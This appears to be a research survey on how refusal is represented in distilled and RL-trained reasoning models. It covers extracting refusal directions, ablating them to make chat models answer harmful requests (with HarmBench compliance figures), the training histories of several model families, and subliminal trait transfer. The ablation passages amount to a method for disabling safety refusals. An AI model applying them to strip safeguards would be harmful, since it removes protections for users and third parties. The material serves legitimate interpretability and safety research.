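# Refusal representations in distilled and reinforcement-learning-trained reasoning models

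## What a refusal direction is and what it means to find it again

Developers train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to decline some requests. A typical model asked how to build a bomb apologizes and offers to help with something else. Researchers have looked for how this behavior is represented in the numbers a model computes between reading a request and writing a reply. In many chat models, they found that one direction in the space of these numbers, called the refusal direction, largely controls whether the model refuses. They can make the model answer harmful requests by erasing this direction, or refuse harmless ones by adding it.

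Reasoning models write out their working at length, called the chain of thought (CoT), before giving a final answer. Developers make these models mainly by training a student to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, or by training a model largely with rewards for its own answers. A student may keep the refusal mechanisms of the models it was built from, while a model trained with rewards may develop some of its own. To tell these possibilities apart, one needs to know what a refusal direction is and what it would mean to find the same one in two models.

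### Activations, layers and positions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector for each one, which is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The vector starts as an entry in a lookup table and then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms what is already there. The layer adds both results to the vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. In this literature, an activation is usually the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

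Position matters because a token's vector can contain information only from that token and the text before it. Chat software wraps each request in a fixed template, with marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. These markers come after the whole request and just before the reply, so they are a natural place to look for a decision about how to reply.

### The arithmetic of a direction

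The usual way to find a refusal direction is subtraction. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests, record the activation at a chosen layer and position for each, and take the average, μ. They do the same with harmless requests to get ν. The direction is the difference in means:

r = μ − ν

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, a vector of length one that keeps only the orientation. Directional ablation then removes from an activation x whatever part of it lies along r̂:

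x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The product r̂ᵀx is a single number, the extent of x along r̂, and multiplying it by r̂ turns it back into a vector that one can subtract. Activation addition pushes the other way, sometimes with a multiplier to set the strength:

x′ = x + r

To compare two directions r and s, researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite:

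cos(r, s) = (r · s) / (‖r‖ ‖s‖)

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that activations average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (2, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). A harmful request with activation (2.5, 0.7) has a component of 2.5 along r̂, and ablation removes it, leaving (0, 0.7). Addition moves the harmless mean from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the harmful mean. Ablation sends both means to (0, 1) rather than turning harmful activations into harmless ones, so later layers lose the coordinate that distinguished the two.

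If a second set of prompts, or a second model, yields the direction (1.2, 1.6), its length is 2 and its dot product with (1, 0) is 1.2, so the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. A cosine of 0.6 can be far too large to be a coincidence and still too small for one vector to replace the other. Ablating the second direction in the first model shrinks the gap between the harmful and harmless means only from 2 to 1.6, which leaves four fifths of the separation. Yet two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in absolute value. The fair baseline is somewhat higher, because real activations are concentrated in a small part of the space.

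### The original finding

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this recipe to 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. The means came from 128 harmful requests, drawn from three public collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

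That gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template position after the request. Using 32 further prompts of each type, they picked the candidate whose ablation lowered refusal the most, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to induce refusal, ablating it had to leave the model's output on harmless requests nearly unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the word "I" that opens many stock refusals. The selected direction came from the last template token in nine of the 13 models, but from the fifth-to-last in both Llama 3 models. The selected layer also varied. It was layer 21 of 80 in the largest Llama 2 model and layer 62 of 80 in the largest Qwen model.

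Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and position led the models to answer most of 100 harmful requests, almost all of which they had refused before. Adding the direction at its original layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation permanently into the weights and measured how often the edited models complied with 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to misuse. The edit raised the compliance rate from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B and from 9.5% to 84.3% for Qwen 14B. Llama 2 7B went from 0% to only 22.6% under its default system prompt, which instructs it to avoid harmful content, but reached 79.9% without that prompt. They guess that the edit removes the model's own refusal mechanism but leaves its ability to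 follow instructions, including an instruction to be careful.

The models mostly kept their other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but its questions touch on misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that prompt refusals. The paper presents the result as an existence proof and warns that it may not hold for models outside the sample.

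### More than one direction

Later evidence weakens the word "single" more than the rest of the claim. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until adding it causes refusal and ablating it prevents refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions spanned by up to five mutually perpendicular vectors, although cones spanned by more vectors were less reliable. They also found that perpendicular directions can interfere with each other. Ablating one weakened the other in later layers because the network mixes them between layers. When they searched for directions that do not interfere with each other, they still found several that control refusal.

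The refusal direction also depends on which requests the researcher uses to compute it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing to help with crimes to refusing questions that leave out necessary information. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them still increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording. Across the three chat models they tested, ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, so the different kinds do have a component in common. But two teams using different prompt sets could extract directions with a cosine of 0.5 from the same weights, so a cosine of 0.5 between two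 different models means little until someone has measured how much the direction varies with the prompt set in a single model.

Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones also mixes two differences: whether the prompt is dangerous and whether the model refuses it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished them by examining requests the model had misjudged, both harmful ones it answered and harmless ones it refused. Activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the last template token. The two resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

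The harmfulness and refusal directions also have different effects. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", as would be expected if that direction triggers refusal but carries little information about harm. Later papers also find that the two directions differ. *HARC* (2026) reports that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the cosine between detecting harm and writing the refusal does not exceed 0.10 at any layer of its multilingual model.

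The distinction between recognizing harm and refusing is probably the most important one in the chat-model literature for studying what a model inherits from its ancestor. A model could recognize harm before anyone trains it to refuse. If a later model shares a "refusal direction" with its ancestor, that direction may therefore represent the recognition of harm rather than refusal.

### How reasoning models are made, and where they can refuse

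In distillation, a strong model, the teacher, writes answers to a large set of prompts, including its reasoning, and a student model learns to predict that text token by token. In a variant, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The student starts from an existing set of weights, called the parent checkpoint, which training adjusts. The usual procedure does not copy the teacher's activations, and the two models often differ in size and architecture, so distillation cannot transfer the teacher's refusal direction as a vector. But if the teacher's text includes refusals, the student learns to write refusals, using whatever internal mechanisms it already has or can develop.

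In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, often several to the same prompt. A rule or another model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grade for a mathematics problem may depend only on the final number, and such a reward provides no training signal about refusal. Developers who want refusals have to reward those too, for instance with a judge model that grades safety, or teach them at another stage. An RL-trained reasoning model also starts from a parent checkpoint and often goes through some supervised training on written examples first. Calling a model RL-trained therefore means that most of its reasoning came from RL, though it may also have learned by imitation.

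Both kinds of model then write a chain of thought, which gives refusal more places to occur. In a chat model, the decision whether to refuse has to happen by the first words of the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that in a reasoning model it could happen as the chain of thought begins, anywhere along it, or at the step from the reasoning to the final answer. The paper's experiments confirm that the chain of thought affects the outcome. Averaging activations over the end of the prompt may therefore produce a different direction from averaging over the chain of thought, and either could reasonably be called a refusal direction. If ablating one of them fails to suppress refusal, that does not show that the model has no refusal direction.

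A model can also reach a refusal through its chain of thought. If it writes there that a request breaks a policy, every later token can draw on that sentence through attention. If an edited chat model still follows a system prompt that tells it to be careful, as in the Llama 2 result above, a reasoning model might also follow a warning it has written itself.

### Four claims in one phrase

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study in which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. If a failure would leave the earlier claim standing, the study tests generalizability instead. By that standard, looking for the chat-model result in a reasoning model is mostly a test of generalizability, since Arditi and colleagues did not claim that the result would extend to reasoning models. The replication target, which is the class of models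 about which a repeated experiment is meant to support a conclusion, also matters. "Distilled students of DeepSeek-R1" is a much narrower target than "reasoning models". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that the field has no settled account of what population its sample models represent.

Even with the target fixed, the statement that the refusal direction "replicates" can mean four things.

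Finding a refusal direction again can mean that refusal can be read from the activations. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates to predict whether the model will refuse. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the audience's expertise could be decoded from the activations, but steering along that direction did not change the model's behavior. The probes that classify best are also not the best for steering. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later computation lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and it improved their power to steer by a median of 118% in Gemma and 17% in Llama.

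A stronger claim is that the direction controls refusal. Testing this requires ablating the direction, adding it, or preferably both. It also requires a control, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) added a harm direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and flipped 23% of the model's judgments. In a stricter test, which matched the size of the push and compared it with a random direction, the harm direction flipped none.

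Ablating a refusal direction can damage a model's other abilities. We learn little about refusal if ablation also destroys the model's ability to think. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points across seven chat models. Reasoning models are more vulnerable, because an error early in a long chain of thought can spoil what follows.

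Finally, it can mean that the same vector works in a related model. The researcher takes a direction computed in one checkpoint and, without recomputing it, tests whether ablating or adding it still changes refusal in another. Using an earlier checkpoint's direction in a later one is called forward transfer, and the reverse is called backward transfer.

Only this last claim tests inheritance. Each of the 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied has a direction that controls refusal with a modest loss of other abilities, but this isn't evidence that Llama 3 inherited its direction from Gemma. Different companies pretrained the two models separately, and a coordinate in one has no counterpart in the other. In Trott's vocabulary, they share a function but not a configuration. Similarly, a new direction extracted from a distilled student, however well it works, doesn't show whether the student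 kept its parent's refusal geometry or built its own, because we would expect to find one in either case. "Related" has to mean descended from the same trained weights, and there is behavioral support for this. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models from one pretraining run fail on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984), while models that share only the pretraining data agree less (0.811).

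Transfer results can be hard to interpret. Many students are easiest to compare with a sibling, a chat model that another team trained from the same pretrained base. If a refusal vector works in both siblings, it may come from the shared base, or both models may have built refusal on the same earlier representation of harm. Neither can have inherited it from the other. If the vector doesn't transfer, the refusal direction may have rotated during training, or the student may now use a different layer or token position. The student's parent checkpoint is a better comparison, where anyone has tested it.

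A model's refusal geometry is the number, orientation, layer and token position of the directions that carry refusal. The questions are whether distilled reasoning models keep a geometry that already existed in their base family, whether models that owe their reasoning largely to reinforcement learning form their own, and what goes wrong when researchers pool results from both.

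## How the models in these studies were trained

Whether a reasoning model kept an earlier model's refusal geometry depends first on which model it was fine-tuned from, and names are an unreliable way to tell. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B contains none of DeepSeek-R1's weights and was not fine-tuned from the Llama chat model that most people have used.

All of these models started as pretrained base models, which developers trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It can include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns to favor the better answer in a pair, and RL. For each model, we need to know which model it started from, whose answers it imitated, what its developers rewarded,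 and whether anyone documented safety training.

Most of the table below comes from four developers' reports: DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) from the Allen Institute for AI. Rows with an asterisk are less certain and do not rest on those reports; they give only the commonly reported outline of a model's history. A dash means the outline does not cover the point.

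| Model | Parent checkpoint | Supervised stages | RL stages | Documented safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | Rule-based rewards for reasoning problems | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | About 800K examples | 1,700 steps after the supervised stage | Safety reward model in the last 400 steps |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | The same 800K examples | None | None named |
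| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same 800K examples | None | None named |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | The same 800K examples | None | None named |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | The same 800K examples | None | None named |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | The same 800K examples | None | None named |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model | The same 800K examples | None | None named, apart from the parent's own |
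| QwQ-32B* | Qwen2.5-32B | A short initial stage | Mathematics and code, then general tasks | — |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B (flagships) | Their own Qwen3 bases | Reasoning by QwQ-32B, later a mix of answers with and without reasoning | Reasoning problems, then general tasks | None named |
| Qwen3-0.6B to 14B and 30B-A3B | Their own Qwen3 bases | Distillation from a flagship | None | None named |
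| gpt-oss-20b | No public base | Safety policies | Reasoning problems, and a judge model for safety | Deliberative alignment, filtered pretraining data |
| Phi-4-reasoning* | Phi-4, a chat model | Reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini | None (a "plus" version adds some) | — |
| Hermes 4* | Llama 3.1 bases for the larger sizes | Synthetic reasoning and chat examples | None | — |
| Skywork-OR1* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B | None beyond the parent's | Mathematics and code | — |
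| Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Base | Reasoning by QwQ-32B and R1, then DPO | Mathematics, code, instructions and chat | Safety prompts in SFT and DPO |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Olmo 3 Base (7B) | None | Mathematics, code, instructions or a general mix | No supervised safety stage |

"None named" is weaker than "none". A developer can include refusals in a large general dataset without mentioning them.

### DeepSeek-R1, step by step

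DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first made R1-Zero, the purest case of the RL route. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and used no supervised examples. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether each was correct and in the right format, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward r with those of the other answers to the same problem:

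Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, A, is called the advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, no answer is above or below the mean, so the problem provides no training signal.

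R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps of this training, and its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. None of these rewards concerned refusal, so if R1-Zero refuses anything, that behavior must come from its base model or be a side effect of the training. It is quite possible that the base model learned to refuse, because DeepSeek found that some web pages in its pretraining data contain many answers written by OpenAI's models, and some of those answers were presumably refusals.

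R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went through a longer sequence:

1. It sampled reasoning from R1-Zero, kept traces with correct answers, and used human annotators and its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to put them into a conversational style. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of these examples, a stage known as the cold start.
2. It applied RL with the same kind of rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
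3. It sampled several answers per prompt from the resulting checkpoint and kept only correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others, such as writing, factual questions and translation, and took part of these from the training data of DeepSeek-V3.
4. It fine-tuned V3-Base on all 800,000 examples, going through them two or three times.
5. It ran a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. General requests, scored by reward models for helpfulness and safety, entered only in the last 400.

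In the fourth step, according to the training details in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base instead of continuing from the checkpoint that had just gone through RL. That checkpoint therefore influenced R1 only through the text it generated, not through its weights. After this step, the model scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, and the last RL stage raised that only to 79.8%. The same stage raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 62.1% to 87.6%.

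R1 is RL-trained in the sense that RL produced the reasoning it learned from, but R1 learned most of that reasoning by imitation, much as the models distilled from it did. If imitation tends to preserve a base model's refusal geometry, we should expect R1 to retain some of its base model's geometry too.

### What the safety reward covered

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses it had labeled safe or unsafe. The RL data for R1 included a separate set of 12,000 questions about harmlessness. The safety reward model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, whereas the helpfulness model scored only the final answer. This stage could therefore have changed R1's reasoning about harmful requests as well as its final answers.

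A model can earn a safety reward without refusing, since it can also respond safely by discussing the risks. DeepSeek prefers such responses to refusals, and the results of its own test of 1,120 sensitive questions are consistent with that preference. R1 declined only 5.6% of the questions and gave unsafe answers to 25.2%, compared with 8.1% and 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures don't isolate the effect of the safety reward, because DeepSeek reports no score on this test for the checkpoint just before training with that reward.

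DeepSeek's public service adds a filter that matches conversations against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to DeepSeek-V3 for review. The filter raises R1's rejection rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. Most refusals collected from the hosted service would therefore come from the filter and have no counterpart in R1's activations, so studies of refusal geometry need the downloadable weights.

### What the six students learned from

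DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on the 800,000 examples and did not train them with RL. The company says it wanted to demonstrate distillation and left RL to other researchers.

According to the data appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*, the reasoning examples used to train the students came from the step 2 checkpoint, before the safety reward model came into use. The remaining examples came from the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline. If the appendix is right, the students never saw text from the finished R1, and the safety reward couldn't have affected them even indirectly. The examples are usually attributed to R1 itself, including by Yamaguchi and colleagues and in another passage of *DeepSeek-R1*.

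A student's refusals probably don't come from R1's safety training. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that nobody has documented any safety-specific training for the students. DeepSeek-V3's data may have contained refusals, and general examples make up 177,812 of the students' 804,745 training samples (22%), but DeepSeek's list of their subjects doesn't mention safety. A student could also have learned to refuse from assistant-like text in its parent's pretraining data.

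### Parents and siblings

Of the six distilled models, only R1-Distill-Llama-70B began as a chat model, according to DeepSeek's list of starting models. It started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The other five started from pretrained base models.

The difference is clearest in terms of weights. Let W be the weights of a pretrained base, C the change from training it as a chat model, and D the change from training on DeepSeek's examples. For most of the students:

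chat model = W + C

student = W + D

R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share the same base weights, but only the Instruct model went through Meta's refusal training. The distilled model therefore cannot have literally inherited the chat model's refusal geometry. If the two models have a similar refusal direction, it may come from the base weights, or distillation may have produced it independently because both models learned from similar kinds of text.

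For the 70B student, the equation is different:

student = W + C + D

C was present in the 70B student when DeepSeek's training began, and that training either preserved or overwrote it. Of the six students, this is the only one for which literal inheritance from a chat model is possible. It is also the largest, and DeepSeek trained it with the lowest learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 8B Llama student and 10⁻⁴ for the smallest Qwen student. A lower rate means smaller adjustments at each step. If the 70B student kept more of an earlier refusal geometry than the 8B one, its parent model, its size and its lower learning rate would all be possible explanations.

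DeepSeek built the 7B Qwen student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the Qwen team made by training the general Qwen2.5-7B base further on mathematical text. The usual chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comes from the general base, so the student and the chat model share only that base. If a refusal vector fails to transfer between them, either the mathematical pretraining or DeepSeek's distillation could be responsible. Testing the vector on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would help separate the two causes.

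Qwen2.5-32B comes close to allowing a direct comparison of distillation and RL. DeepSeek used it as the base for a distilled student and, separately, trained it with RL alone on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. The RL model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the student. The two models would be well suited to a study of refusal geometry, since they share a base and neither has documented safety training. However, DeepSeek's list of released models includes only the student. QwQ-32B reportedly shares this base, but it had a supervised stage before RL and further training on general tasks afterward.

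### Two kinds of Qwen3

The Qwen3 family includes models trained by both routes. The two flagships were trained in four stages. The developers first trained them on solutions generated by QwQ-32B, deliberately using few samples and training steps. The second stage was RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the third, the developers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, so that users can switch the chain of thought on or off. The last stage was RL on more than 20 kinds of general task.

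The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists instruction following, format, human preferences, tool use and specialized scenarios as the goals of that last stage, but not safety. However, the stage used a reward model trained on human preferences, and people may well have preferred refusals to some harmful answers, so it could still have taught the model some refusal.

The six smaller models skipped these stages. They were first trained to imitate answers from larger models. They then generated their own answers, and training moved the probabilities they assigned to each token toward those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. This second phase falls between imitation and RL, because the student trains on its own text but gets a target from the teacher for every token instead of one score for the whole answer. The developers do not describe the prompts in enough detail to tell whether they included harmful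 requests. If they did, the student would have been trained, token by token, on how its teacher refuses them.

Yamaguchi and colleagues give Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher of Qwen3-8B, whereas the Qwen team names both flagship models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, as teachers without saying which students each one taught. Either way, Qwen3-8B is a distilled model, unlike Qwen3-32B, although their names suggest that they differ only in size. The Qwen team never released the base model for Qwen3-32B, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot compare Qwen3-32B with the model it was trained from.

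### gpt-oss and explicit refusal training

gpt-oss-20b is an RL-trained model with a much fuller account of safety training. OpenAI filtered harmful content out of its pretraining data, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and trained its reasoning with RL techniques similar to those behind o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. It also used deliberative alignment to teach the model to refuse a wide range of requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe this method as having two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to recall written safety policies and reason about them. In the second, RL rewards it according to a judge model that takes safety into account.

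Their study compares gpt-oss-20b with three distilled models: R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. Differences between gpt-oss-20b and the distilled models could equally come from RL, deliberative alignment or the filtered pretraining data. OpenAI's card also covers only finished models, so there is no base checkpoint for testing whether the refusal geometry existed before post-training. Results from gpt-oss-20b can therefore show how one RL-trained model represents refusal, but not whether RL created that representation.

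### Mixed routes

Skywork-OR1's developers reportedly took DeepSeek's distilled Qwen students and trained them further with RL on mathematics and code. This reverses the order used for Qwen3-8B, which was distilled from a teacher that had already been through RL. Skywork-OR1's parent is public and is itself a reasoning model, so comparing the two could show what RL does to a refusal geometry after distillation, but not what it would do to a pretrained base. Phi-4-reasoning reportedly began from Microsoft's chat model Phi-4, so its true parent is a chat model, as is the 70B Llama student's.

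Olmo 3 is the best documented of these families because its developers released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Training for Olmo 3 Think began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples. QwQ-32B generated many of the math and code solutions, and R1 generated the answers to the chat and safety prompts. About 90,000 of the 7B model's examples (4%) came from safety collections. The next stage was DPO, which used a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and a worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B for each prompt, and the final stage was RL.

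Olmo 3 Think 7B got most of its mathematical ability by imitation, before that final stage of RL. It scored 69.6% on AIME 2024 after supervised training alone and 71.6% at the end. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar pattern in output diversity. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On average, supervised training removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and RL restored only 4 points. They measured text, not activations, but their results suggest that much of the difference between this model and its base arose before RL began. A study that sorts released models into "distilled" and "RL-trained" could put Olmo 3 Think in either group, and readers would draw different conclusions from the same result.

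RL can still affect safety in such a model. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the RL stage of the 32B version from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Safety was not one of the four subject areas they list for this stage, though some of the chat prompts may have involved it. We can't tell from the score whether the refusal geometry changed or the model just used its existing geometry better.

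The developers of Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by contrast, applied RL directly to the 7B base, without SFT or DPO. The resulting model kept 93% of the base's diversity in tests by Karouzos and colleagues. The developers had included some instruction data and reasoning traces in a late stage of the base's pretraining to prepare it for later training, so even RL-Zero started from a model already trained on some assistant answers.

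Karouzos and colleagues note that supervised training of the family's chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint rather than from the base model. This reverses the usual order, in which a reasoning model is trained from a chat model. If a refusal vector from the Think checkpoint also works in Instruct, Instruct may have inherited it.

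## What theory predicts about inherited and newly formed refusal

A reasoning model's training history identifies the checkpoints that could have passed on its refusal geometry, but isn't enough to establish where the geometry came from. It could come from pretraining, from refusals in the text the model imitated, from traits hidden in a teacher's harmless text, or from the rewards used to train the model. Researchers comparing the model with its parent checkpoint should see different results depending on the source, although the expected results overlap.

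### Four possible sources

Pretraining may have already formed the refusal geometry (along with the parent's chat training, for the 70B Llama student), and reasoning training may have left it unchanged. If so, directions extracted from the parent and the reasoning model should have high cosine similarity, and each vector should work in the other model. Backward transfer is harder to test when the parent is a base model that rarely refuses, because ablation has few refusals to remove. Researchers instead have to check whether the base model starts refusing when they add the reasoning model's vector.

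The model may instead have learned to refuse from the text it was trained to imitate, including chains of thought about whether a request is safe. If training attached refusals to a representation of harm that the parent already had, forward transfer should work, because ablating that representation removes what triggers the refusal. Backward transfer should mostly fail, because the parent represents harm but has nothing that turns that representation into a refusal. If training also created a new representation of harm, the cosine should be low and transfer should fail in both directions.

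A teacher's harmless text may also carry its tendency to refuse. If so, training on that text should shift the student's activations along the teacher's refusal direction, and that same direction should affect refusal in the student. These predictions can be tested only if the two models share an activation space.

Finally, RL may have rewarded refusals. If RL forms new refusal directions, their cosine similarity with the direction from the pre-RL checkpoint should fall during training, and transfer between the two checkpoints should weaken both ways. But RL could also make the model use an old direction more often. The cosine similarity would then stay high and transfer would work both ways, as it would if pretraining were the only source, even though the model would refuse more.

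Refusal in a reasoning model is likely to mix inherited and new components, and cosine similarity is a poor measure of that mixture. Suppose the representations of harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 0) in the parent and by (1, 1) in the reasoning model, which kept the old coordinate and added a new one. The cosine between these two differences is 0.71, which looks like strong inheritance. But ablating the parent's direction in the reasoning model leaves a difference of (0, 1), which may be enough to cause refusal.

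### How harmless text can carry a trait

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait, and called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on those numbers. The copy came to prefer owls too.

Their explanation concerns gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the weights reduces an error fastest. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core, which works like this:

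1. The teacher and the student start from the same weights, θ₀. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change to these weights, Δ.
2. This changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs by about JΔ. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes.
3. The student is still at θ₀, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by the same JΔ. One training step to close this gap changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ.
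4. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖². A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves partly toward the teacher unless the trait leaves no trace in the outputs.
5. If Δ came from a small gradient step that strengthened the trait in the teacher, a student step that overlaps with Δ strengthens it in the student as well.

Step 3 fails if the student starts from different weights. Most of the gap between the outputs then comes from ordinary differences between the two models, and the student closes it using its own Jacobian, so the overlap need not be positive. If the architectures differ, the overlap isn't defined, because Δ consists of changes to weights that the student doesn't have. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the student can trace a shift in outputs back to the right bias only if it shares the internal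 structures that turned the bias into that shift.

The argument applies to only one small step, but the effect can persist through longer training. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a small teacher network to classify handwritten digits. They then trained a student with the same initial weights only to match three extra outputs of the teacher, unrelated to any digit, on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of digits correctly. The cosine between the gradient for matching the teacher and the gradient for classifying digits averaged 0.0075, but it was positive at 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each step that pointed toward better digit classification, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance.

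In language models, the trait that passes from teacher to student can be a single vector. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a vector to its activations, and that fine-tuning shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found that refusal can also pass this way between teachers and students built from the same chat model.

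Hidden refusal traits should transfer only weakly from DeepSeek's R1 to its distilled students, because the students were built on different base models. If any model in this family inherited such traits, R1 is a more likely candidate than its students, because it was trained to imitate reasoning from a checkpoint with the same base.

### Does the channel really need a shared start?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict the strict version of this requirement in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave small models a preference for an animal, then trained other models on number sequences that the first models generated. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures,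 14% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Preferences can therefore pass between unrelated models, but only weakly, at least through number sequences.

Other results fit the weaker version. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of the teacher's Qwen model partly learned the teacher's skill at counting letters from its answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

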